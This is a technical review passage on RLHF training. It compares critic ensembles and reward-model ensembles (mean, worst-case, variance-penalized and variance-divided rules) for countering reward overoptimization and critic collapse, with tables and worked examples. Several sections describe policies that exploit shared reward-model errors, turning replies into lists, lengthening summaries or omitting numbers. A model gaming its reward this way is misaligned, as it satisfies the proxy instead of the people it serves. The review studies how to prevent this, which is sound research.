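The training loss was stable, but the value estimates collapsed towards the bottom of their range, probably because the underestimate from taking the minimum compounds. If three heads have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, their minimum is about 0.85 too low on average. When the training targets contain that minimum, all three heads learn the lower value, and the next minimum is lower still. The loss can stay smooth during this collapse because it measures only how closely the critic matches its own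 low targets.

The experiments trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on either mathematics or science questions. The training labels came from a majority vote over five of the original model's answers, so some were wrong. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | PPO | Robust Bellman PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 58.40 | 60.56 | 66.45 |
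| Mathematics | Science | 3.16 | 3.22 | 4.04 |
| Science | Mathematics | 63.27 | 60.74 | 66.48 |
| Science | Science | 2.76 | 3.56 | 3.83 |

Taking the minimum helped on the subject the model was trained on but hurt when a model trained on science was tested on mathematics. Over all seven benchmarks, it scored 35.98 against PPO's 34.72 after training on mathematics, and 36.23 against 37.34 after training on science. These differences are small, and most of the deficit after science training comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The science scores are also hard to interpret because they include 2% to 5% on GPQA, normally a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%.

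A third experiment, closer to classical RLHF, used multi-turn dialogue with a learned reward model. Robust Bellman PPO has no score here because the model trained with it failed to keep to the required response format. On unfamiliar tasks, that model often wrote long, incoherent responses. A critic that underestimates values equally everywhere should favour short responses when λ is below 1, so the damage probably involved more than that.

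DVPO's method is less pessimistic. Its critic has three heads that each predict a distribution of returns, and it averages their predictions instead of taking the lowest. Extra loss terms widen the upper end of the distribution and narrow the lower end to limit the effect of noisy low rewards. PPO then uses the mean of the resulting advantage distribution.

DVPO had the best overall average in all three experiments, but the gain depends heavily on the size of the tails that these terms act on. After science training, a tail size of 0.1 gave an average of 39.63, while sizes of 0.05 and 0.2 gave 36.97 and 37.41, close to ordinary PPO's 37.34. In dialogue, DVPO scored 86.79%, only 0.53 percentage points above the model before reinforcement learning (86.26%), and PPO scored 85.20%.

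### Averaging several critics

An ensemble can also reduce the critic's noise without lowering its predictions. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried this in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (October 2025), using critics much smaller than the policy. They found that a single 0.6-billion-parameter critic could improve an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less than a full-sized critic could.

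Adding a second small critic and averaging the predictions brought little further improvement. Both critics started from the same pretrained checkpoint and trained on the same responses, and their predictions were almost identical. In older reinforcement learning, critics usually start from random weights, so they differ from the beginning.

The effect of this similarity is easy to calculate. If two critics have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of

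σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two critics halves the variance if their errors are independent but doesn't reduce it if their errors are identical. Taking the minimum of two similar critics also adds little pessimism. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lower of the two predictions is below the true value by an average of σ√((1 − ρ)/π), where ρ is the correlation between the errors. The average gap is 0.56σ when the errors are independent and 0.06σ when their correlation is 0.99.

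Liu and colleagues made the critics differ by training them on the same prompts but different responses. A random split of the data could give the critics different prompts, and the researchers warn that the resulting disagreements could become unstable and even cause the policy to collapse. When the responses to each prompt were split between the critics, their predictions clearly diverged, and the average of those predictions guided the policy better. Two critics seemed best, since adding more increased computation without a proportional gain.

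The complete method, AsyPPO, also uses the disagreement between the critics. It skips the policy update at tokens where they agree most, on the theory that little is left to learn there. In one test that reused each batch heavily, skipping the 20% of tokens with the most agreement raised accuracy by about six points. AsyPPO also excludes the tokens with the most disagreement from the entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to vary its choices. It still uses the critics' average value for states where they disagree and continues to learn from those states, whereas a pessimistic method would lower their value.

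AsyPPO outperformed ordinary PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies, all trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. It also reduced peak memory by 20% and the time per training step by around 20 seconds, because its critics are smaller. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics replaced one as large as the policy.

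## How reward ensembles are combined, and what they achieve

A reward ensemble changes only the reward that PPO maximizes. It combines the models' scores for each finished response into one number, and PPO trains on that number as if it came from a single reward model.

### Three rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, Rₖ of k reward models:

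- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score, min Rᵢ.
- **Uncertainty-weighted score:** the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

This λ sets how much disagreement between the reward models costs a response. It has nothing to do with the λ in GAE.

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

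| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Weighted score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.618 | 1.13 |
| Response B | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.003 | 1.32 |

Four of the five models score B higher, but model 5 scores A so highly that A has the higher mean. If PPO used the mean as its reward, the policy would learn to write more responses like A and so exploit whatever error caused model 5 to overrate it. The lowest score and the weighted score are both higher for B.

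Taking the lowest score protects against an exploit as long as at least one model does not overrate it, and there is no setting to tune. However, a single model that underrates a good response can give it a low combined score. If model 4 had given B a score of 0.5, B's lowest score would have been below A's.

The ranking under the weighted score depends on λ. In the example, B ranks above A only if λ is above about 0.19. At λ = 0.1, A scores 1.38 and B scores 1.32. The right value of λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same ranking.

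None of the rules helps if the models make the same mistake. Suppose A deserves a score of 1, but all five models share a fault and give it 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0. The mean is 3.0, the lowest score is 2.9, and the variance is only 0.004. A now ranks first by a wide margin under all three rules.

### Scores without a common zero

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so each model in an ensemble may add a different constant to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median and minimum of the models' scores are then meaningless.

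Subtracting 3 from both of model 5's scores in the example gives 0.0 for A and −1.7 for B, so A still scores 1.7 points higher. But model 5's scores are now the lowest for both responses, so the worst-case rule uses only those scores and picks A. The weighted score at λ = 0.5 also switches to A. The mean is still 0.12 higher for A.

Eisenstein and colleagues give all the models roughly the same zero point by adding a small term to each reward model's loss. The term is 0.01 times the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, so it pulls that sum towards zero.

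Differences in the constants added to each model's scores can account for much of the apparent disagreement between reward models. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning problems, the variance of the ten scores for the preferred response averaged 4.71, but the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses averaged only 0.09. On chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so the models also disagreed substantially about which response was better and by how much.

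### The first systematic test

Coste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles against overoptimization in RLHF for language models. They used Gao and colleagues' set-up, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. Their gold model had seven billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that trained it on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

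The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts.
2. The gold model chose the better response in each pair. In half of the experiments, the researchers then flipped 25% of these labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.
3. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons. The five differed only in random seed, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Most results come from reward models with 44 million parameters.
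4. They optimized the policy against a single reward model or against the ensemble, and the gold model scored the results.

The best-of-n sampling experiments used n as high as 12,500. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and weighted-score rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

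Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. With no KL penalty, the worst-case and weighted scores reduced it but did not stop it. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, both prevented it with almost no loss in final quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the policy too close to its starting point and made it clearly worse.

The ensemble and the KL penalty therefore had different effects, and PPO needed both. Extending one set of runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and the small penalty, did not bring overoptimization back.

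The spread of the ensemble's scores during PPO helps explain why the two pessimistic rules did better than the mean. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the weighted score with λ = 0.1. Training on the mean led the policy towards responses that some models overrated and others did not, and the variance penalty removed most of the reward for those responses.

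An ensemble also avoids having to guess which reward model is safe. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss on held-out comparisons was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. Choosing the model with the lowest loss would therefore not have been a reliable way to avoid overoptimization.

The size of the benefit depends on how it is measured. With PPO and noisy labels, policies trained on the weighted score beat those trained on single reward models 59% to 63% of the time across three sizes of reward model. Policies trained on the mean score won 51% of the time with the smallest reward models and 56% with the largest. Ensembles of four reward models did nearly as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

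The sample responses give some idea of what the gold score doesn't measure. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on one reward model named the right airport and then repeatedly said that it was a major hub. The two policies trained on the pessimistic rules gave shorter and more varied answers but misplaced the airport, which is less than 20 miles south of the city. One put it 43 miles away, and the other put it 70 miles to the east.

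The set-up also favours ensembles because the researchers flipped labels at random, so the wrong labels did not consistently reward any particular bad feature. Human annotators may make more systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and five reward models trained on the same comparisons would all learn them.

### Different fine-tuning, different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network would make similar errors, however they were fine-tuned. To test this, they pretrained a T5 language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to three billion parameters.

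The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. For the summarization task, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when the researchers used them to select responses. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 points compared with a random summary. Scores from models that shared its pretraining rose 89% as much, and scores from models with a different pretraining seed rose 76% as much. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same summary out of 16 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two that shared their pretraining.

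The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, either from one pretrained network with five fine-tuning seeds or from five separately pretrained networks. For the three-billion-parameter ensembles, the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the best of 64 summaries, or of 32 assistant replies, beat a response from the starting policy. A larger reward model judged the comparisons. Single reward models of this size averaged 85.3% for summaries and 77.9% for replies.

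| Task | Seeds that differ | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Fine-tuning | 87.3 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| Summaries | Pretraining | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Replies | Fine-tuning | 80.5 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Replies | Pretraining | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.2 |

The source of the differences between models mattered at least as much as the rule for combining their scores. Taking the mean did best in every row, and taking the lowest score did worst or tied for worst, the reverse of what Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels. One likely reason is that they searched through up to 12,500 responses, while a search through 32 or 64 is much less likely to find the rare response that one model badly overrates. With the smallest reward models, which make more errors, the two pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean on summaries.

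PPO pushes a policy much further than choosing among 64 responses does, and the ensembles differed more under PPO. The next table shows the judge's average score for assistant replies after PPO with the mean reward from an ensemble of the smallest reward models. Lower rows give the policy more freedom to move.

| KL coefficient η | Single reward model | Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, pretraining seeds |
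|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At η = 0.1, the ensembles made little difference because the penalty already kept the policy close to its starting point. When the penalty was loosened, the policy trained with a single reward model got worse immediately. With an ensemble that varied the pretraining seed, the policy improved before it declined, so the ensemble delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. At η = 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tuning ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. With the three-billion-parameter reward models, the ensembles' scores were still rising at η = 0.025.

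The larger reward model may score responses too generously because it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was used to evaluate. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare responses. This evaluation also favoured the ensembles over single reward models, but it detected more cases in which further PPO training made the responses worse.

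### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that PPO had taught the policies. They found five, and in each case the ensemble of separately pretrained models encouraged the habit just as its members did:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the human comparisons were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After PPO, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
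- Summaries of online posts doubled in length, although the summaries that people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected.
- The same summaries copied longer passages. The longest stretch taken word for word from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers. A summary that states fewer facts has fewer chances to contradict its source.

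This is the second version of the five-model example, in which every model overrates response A. The researchers suggest that the models disagree usefully about responses like those in the training comparisons, but extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy has moved far from those responses. The scores then agree closely, so a rule based on disagreement has nothing to penalize. On the news summaries, where every model rewarded short answers, ensembles brought little improvement.

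The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues used ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and these were enough when combined with a small KL penalty. But their "true" preferences came from a reward model, and their label errors were random. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human comparisons and continued PPO roughly to convergence at each setting. This second set of results is probably closer to what a developer would see in practice, where an ensemble removes errors that individual models make by accident but keeps those they learned from shared data.

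### One formula behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) shows that all three rules follow from one expression. The paper represents a response's reward as a probability distribution p over possible values. For an ensemble, p gives each model's score equal weight.

The derivation imagines an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q but pays for the change. The price is β times the KL divergence between Q and p, and the effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

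r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }

The best choice for the adversary is to shift weight towards low scores, with Q(r) proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β). Writing C for the average of exp(−r/β) under p, the logarithm of Q(r)/p(r) is −r/β − log C. The KL cost is therefore −E_Q[r] − β log C. The first part cancels the expected reward, which leaves

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If β is very large, any change is too expensive, Q stays equal to p, and the effective reward is the mean. If β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst case. In between, the formula expands into

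r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance, and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The weighted score is then exact, with λ = 1/(2β).

Applied to the five-model example, the formula gives these values:

| β | Response A, full formula | Response A, mean minus σ²/(2β) | Response B, full formula |
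|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | −1.65 | 1.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | −29.48 | 1.27 |

The full formula moves from A's mean of 1.44 towards its lowest score of 0.90 as β shrinks. The variance version agrees with it at β = 10 but falls far below every score in the ensemble at β = 0.1. A's scores are not close to normally distributed, and the variance term treats model 5's unusually high score as if an equally extreme low score were just as likely.

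Hahami and colleagues propose setting β equal to the KL coefficient η, so that λ no longer needs tuning, and they recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles. But at the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value they preferred for best-of-n sampling. The two coefficients need not be equal, as Hahami and colleagues say, and setting them equal would be unwise on reward scales like those in the example. They also note that a variance estimate from five reward models has a typical error of about 71%, and a large λ would magnify this error.

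The paper reports no training experiments. Its only numerical illustration is a hypothetical ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspicious response highly while two do not. It gives a clearer account of the assumption behind each rule. Taking the mean amounts to ignoring uncertainty, and taking the minimum amounts to assuming that the most critical model is right.

Pessimism is itself an assumption. A related derivation that averages over the uncertainty, with no adversary, gives +β log E[exp(r/β)]. This is never below the mean, so disagreement between the models would raise a response's reward. The case for pessimism is that PPO pushes the policy toward overrated responses.

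Another way to obtain pessimistic scores, without an ensemble, is to fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues that does this.

### Mixing a best guess with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, tried to make the worst case less severe. They argue that training on the minimum alone tends to produce a policy that is mediocre everywhere. Their objective is a weighted average

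w × (best-guess reward) + (1 − w) × (lowest reward)

The best guess and the worst case both come from one reward model with five output heads on a common network. Each head produces a mean and a standard deviation for the reward, and the head with the smallest standard deviation provides the best guess. With w = 1, the method is ordinary RLHF on the best guess, and with w = 0 it optimizes only the worst case.

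They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with PPO and tested it on benchmarks covering knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher than with ordinary RLHF at w = 0.4 and 1.40% higher at w = 0.6. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42% and 2.03%. On some tests, including the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K, ordinary RLHF got worse between step 200 and step 800.

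These benchmarks mostly measure skills the model already had, so the gains may reflect less forgetting rather than responses people would like better. Any rule that weakens the reward signal could reduce forgetting by making the policy change less. One of the team's own experiments is consistent with this explanation. They replaced the reward with random numbers or zeros and trained for 200 steps. Benchmark scores fell most with ordinary random rewards, less with the lowest of five random numbers, and least when every reward was zero. Taking the lowest of five independent, normally distributed numbers reduces the standard deviation by about a third, so this reward was closer to a constant.

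Another comparison is harder to explain in this way. Yan and colleagues trained one policy on the highest of the five scores and another on the lowest. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks. It progressed more slowly at first on some tasks but kept improving, while the other policy gradually declined. If the errors are symmetric, the highest and lowest scores are about equally spread out, so the difference probably comes from exploits. The highest score is inflated if any one head overrates a response, but the lowest is inflated only if all five do. A policy trained on the mean performed in between and also tended to decline late in training.

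### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues use the ensemble's disagreement differently. They ask how likely training on noisy rewards is to leave the policy worse than it started. In a small simulated problem with three possible responses, one of which had an overestimated and very uncertain reward, the policy got worse in 39% of trials when training ignored the uncertainty and in 0.15% when training accounted for it.

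The KL penalty limits the policy's movement without accounting for how reliable the scores are. Their main theorem is that, if the errors in the scores are normally distributed around the true rewards, the limit with the lowest risk for small updates depends on the covariance of those errors and restricts movement towards uncertain responses more.

This limit is impractical for long responses, so their method, risk-aware policy optimization (RAPO), keeps the KL limit and changes the score instead:

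S = (R − c) / σ²

Here R is the score, σ² is the ensemble's variance for that response, and c is an average score for the prompt, weighted towards reliable scores. A response that scores 2 points above c with a variance of 4 gets 0.5, while one that scores only 1 point above c with a variance of 0.5 gets 2. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty always lowers a response's score. Dividing by a high variance instead shrinks good and bad scores alike towards zero, so an unreliable score has little effect on PPO training in either direction.

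They tested the method with PPO on two policies, using an ensemble of 20 reward models with about a billion parameters each. The gold model was the AlpacaFarm reward model that Coste and colleagues had used. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the trained policy was worse than the starting one, at the tightest and the loosest of five limits on how far the policy could move.

| Policy | Limit | Plain PPO | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | RAPO |
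|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 27.7 | 26.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 4.7 |

The variance penalty gave nearly the same results as plain PPO. This is a weak test of Coste and colleagues' rule, although it looks like a failed replication. Banerjee and colleagues describe λ = 0.1 as the best setting in the earlier study, but Coste and colleagues preferred 0.5 for best-of-n sampling. In the five-model example, 0.1 is too small to change the ranking.

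But a larger λ might not have helped. In simulations with 50 possible responses, plain optimization made the policy worse 16.3% of the time. With a variance penalty, the figure was 16.9% at λ = 0.1 and 29.1% at λ = 1, while with the covariance-based limit it was 5.5%. A variance penalty changes the scores themselves, so it can rank a mediocre response with a reliable score above a better one with an uncertain score. Whether a given λ is harmful again depends on the scale of the rewards.

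RAPO's advantage on Qwen2.5 is large, but the measure shows only whether a policy got worse, not how much it improved, so a very cautious method could do well on it with small gains. The theorem also covers only small updates, and RAPO's combination of a rescaled score with a KL limit approximates the version that the theorem supports. When the researchers tested this approximation on sets of 16 candidate responses, where they could calculate the best solution exactly, it achieved about half of the possible reduction in risk if the starting policy strongly favoured some candidates.

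The theory also assumes that the reward models' errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover the shared exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Dividing by the variance could make such exploits worse. If all five reward models overrate lists by the same amount, their variance is small, and dividing by it gives the mistaken score more weight.

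## Whether a pessimistic reward would steady the critic

Most studies of reward ensembles measure overoptimization. Lin and colleagues suggested a pessimistic ensemble for a different problem, a critic whose loss rose before or along with the policy's collapse. Their suggestion rests on four assumptions:

1. Collapse begins in the critic.
2. The critic fails largely because the reward model makes errors.
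3. A pessimistic score is easier for the critic to predict than a single reward model's score.
4. The reward models disagree about the responses that upset the critic.

A pessimistic ensemble could prevent collapse even if some of these are false. If an exploit damages the policy directly and the critic's rising loss is only a symptom, removing the reward for the exploit would still help. But the ensemble would then be protecting against overoptimization, and it would not help a developer whose critic fails for some other reason.

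### Whether collapse begins in the critic

The best evidence that it can comes from Zhou and colleagues' repeated coding runs, where changing only the critic's training made collapses rarer. Those runs used verifiable rewards.

Fu and colleagues provide some evidence about learned rewards. They trained their four base models with PPO, A2C (an actor-critic method without PPO's clipping) and GRPO (which has no critic). The table shows the results of training the policy on the reward model's raw scores.

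| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Overoptimized | Collapsed | Mild overoptimization |
| Gemma 2 9B | Collapsed | Collapsed | Mild overoptimization |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Collapsed | Stable | Overoptimized |
| Qwen3-4B | Stable | Stable | Stable |

All four collapses happened in runs with a critic. The reward never collapsed under GRPO, which has no critic, though Llama's win rate against its starting model fell from about 68% to 52% while the learned reward kept rising. The closest comparison is Gemma 2 9B, where PPO and GRPO used the same policy learning rate and trained for the same share of an epoch. The two methods differ in other ways, such as GRPO's division by the spread of each group's rewards, so the missing critic is a likely explanation but not the only possible one.

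*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the critic in a variant of PPO had an explained variance above 0.95 late in each run, after the reward had collapsed. The paper concludes that a well-fit critic does not prevent collapse, but a high explained variance after the collapse doesn't show that the critic was well fit before it.

The policy also limits how high explained variance can be. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and a policy solves each problem half of the time. Before a response begins, even a perfect critic can only predict 0.5, which gives an explained variance of 0. Suppose the policy then collapses, so that it always solves a fifth of the problems and never the rest. A critic that predicts 1 for the solved problems and 0 for the others now has an explained variance of 1, although the average reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.

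In one of Zhou and colleagues' search runs, the critic's explained variance stayed positive while performance fell, so the critic was probably not the main cause of the decline. *EVPO* (2026) found that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. At λ = 1, which Zhou and colleagues used, a positive value means that the critic makes the advantages less noisy than a constant baseline would.

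### Whether the reward model's errors upset the critic

Critics also fail when the reward comes from a checker, as in the runs of Zhou and colleagues, so a critic can fail without errors from a reward model.

They could still make failure more likely when the reward is learned. A checker's reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, whereas a learned score usually has no upper limit. If a policy's responses to a prompt are equally likely to score 2 or 10, the variance is 16, which is 64 times the checker's maximum. Noise in the returns enlarges the critic's gradients, so one exploit with a very high score could disturb the critic far more than any reward from a checker.

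*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) attributes the PPO instability reported in earlier work to large fluctuations in the average and range of the reward model's scores. These fluctuations need not be errors, since an accurate reward model would produce similar ones if the responses really were improving. The paper's remedy is to normalize the scores with a moving average and a moving standard deviation, which requires only one reward model. One drawback is that when the scores stop rising, the gradients stay about as large as before but become chaotic.

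The collapses that Lin and colleagues saw at KL coefficients below 0.05 are consistent with reward-model error, but also with a critic that lags behind the policy. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the responses that the reward model can score reliably. It also lets the policy change more, so the critic's predictions go out of date even if every score is correct.

Other runs with little or no KL penalty are inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the reward and gave the KL term in the policy's loss a coefficient of only 0.001. Several of their runs collapsed despite a reliable reward. Coste and colleagues trained with a learned reward and no KL penalty, and describe the result as overoptimization. They saw so little variation between seeds that they ran most of their PPO settings only once. A weak or absent KL penalty therefore doesn't always lead to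 collapse, and when it does, the reward model is not necessarily the cause.

### Whether a pessimistic score is easier to predict

Yan and colleagues argue that adding a worst-case term narrows the distribution of rewards, which makes training more like training with a constant reward and therefore more stable. The critic can easily predict a constant reward, although the policy learns nothing from it. But a pessimistic rule narrows the distribution only when the reward models in the ensemble disagree in certain ways.

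Suppose an unfinished response has ten equally likely endings, and two reward models both give nine of them a score of 1. The tenth ending gets 11 from the first model and 1 from the second. If the critic trains on the first model's scores alone, its returns have a variance of 9. If it trains on the lower of the two scores for each ending, every return is 1 and the variance is zero.

Now suppose there are two equally likely endings. Both models score the first ending 1, but they score the second 0 and 2. The mean score is 1 for both endings, so a critic trained on the mean has a constant target. The variance between the models is 0 for the first ending and 1 for the second. Subtracting half this variance as a penalty makes the endings worth 1 and 0.5, so the critic's target now has a variance of 0.0625 across the endings.

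The table gives the variance of the returns in both examples.

| Reward | One of ten endings overrated | Disagreement about one of two endings |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 9 | 0.25 |
| Mean score | 2.25 | 0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 5.06 | 0.0625 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.25 |

In the example with ten endings, the overrated one has a mean score of 6 and a variance of 25, so the penalty reduces its reward to −6.5. The critic then has to fit a rare, very low return instead of a rare, very high one. In the example with two endings, the disagreement penalty gives a steadier target than the first model alone, but the mean score without the penalty is steadier than both.

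Averaging also works best against ordinary noise. Suppose each of five reward models adds an independent, normally distributed error to every score. The variance of the error that remains depends on the rule and on the size of the errors:

| Reward | Errors with standard deviation 1 | Errors with standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Mean score | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.28 | 8.3 |
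| Lowest score | 0.45 | 4.0 |

If the critic only needs a less noisy target, averaging the ensemble's scores is better than pessimism. Taking the lowest score works better when errors are rare and inflate the reward, but it also keeps any rare score that is much too low. However, PPO makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, so over a long training run the protection against inflated scores should matter more.

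A target can also be hard to predict because it keeps changing. With a disagreement penalty, the critic has to predict how much the reward models will disagree about the finished response, and the amount of disagreement changes as the policy changes.

The problem could be greater in a method from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They use a single reward model, which computes a score by multiplying an embedding e(x, a), the output of its last hidden layer, by a list of weights. The method looks for the weights within a confidence region that are worst for the policy's current average response. Apart from terms that are the same for every response, the score becomes

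r(x, a) − b e(x, a)·M⁻¹g / √(g·M⁻¹g)

Here g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, M summarizes the embeddings in the comparison data, and b sets the size of the confidence region.

As the policy changes, g changes, so the same response gets a different score. Suppose M is the identity matrix and b is 1. The score of a response with the embedding (2, 1) then falls by 2 if g points along the first feature, and by 1 if it points along the second. The critic therefore has to track a changing reward as well as a changing policy. The method is meant to be less pessimistic than a separate penalty on each response. Zhang and colleagues judge it by how well it prevents overoptimization, so its effect on the critic is unknown.

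The closest experimental evidence on easier targets comes from Fu and colleagues, whose bounded reward gave a steadier critic loss than raw scores did. Part of that difference may come from the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 10 divides the squared loss by 100, even if the critic's predictions are no better relative to the returns. Explained variance would not change, because the scale cancels out.

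They also prove that the variance of the returns can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999 this limit is a million, far too high to explain anything. A stronger argument is that a single final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

Controlling the spread of the rewards did not by itself protect the policy. Fu and colleagues tested an alternative that subtracts the running mean from each score and divides the result by the running standard deviation. After one epoch of PPO, the policy won only 0.03% of length-adjusted comparisons with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, compared with 70.8% for the policy trained with the bounded reward.

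### Whether the reward models disagree in the right places

A pessimistic rule lowers a response's reward relative to the mean only if the reward models disagree about it. In the earlier example of an exploited phrase, half of the responses scored 10, the rest scored 2, and a critic that predicted 2 for all of them had a mean squared error of 32. If one model in an ensemble of five had scored the responses with the phrase at 2, the lowest score would be 2 for every response and the critic's error would be zero. If all five had scored them at 10, the error would still be 32.

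When Coste and colleagues trained on the ensemble's mean score, the reward models increasingly disagreed, and a pessimistic reward can penalize that disagreement. But Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that every model rewarded, and an ensemble would not protect the critic from those.

Truncation may also make returns noisy without making the reward models disagree. Suppose half of a policy's responses to a prompt hit the length limit, and every reward model gives the finished responses 3 and the truncated ones −1. The returns have a variance of 4, but the models agree on every score, so the mean, the lowest score and the weighted score all give the critic the same noisy target. Pessimistic rewards also don't help a critic that started out underrating unfinished responses, because that error is in the critic's own predictions.

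Reward models can also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the critic. In the ten-model ensemble of Banerjee and colleagues, the median variance of the scores for preferred responses was above 3.81 in every dataset, and some values reached 10. They attribute the spread to genuine disagreement about preferences, caused by randomness in training. But disagreement doesn't help steady the critic if it is the same for every response to a prompt, as it would be if each model added its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. Such disagreement wouldn't identify the responses that cause large errors, and the critic could learn it from the prompt alone.

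### What the ensemble studies have measured

No RLHF study found so far compares critic loss, explained variance or the share of collapsed runs between a reward ensemble and a single reward model. Coste and colleagues mainly report the gold score, the KL divergence and the variance between the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues tabulate final rewards for KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.3. Yan and colleagues judge stability by whether benchmark accuracy holds up in longer training.

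Limited memory is one reason for the gap. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) ran into the same memory limit as Lin and colleagues and could not test an ensemble of fully separate reward models under PPO. It tested lighter ensembles instead and averaged their members' scores, so its results don't bear on pessimism either.

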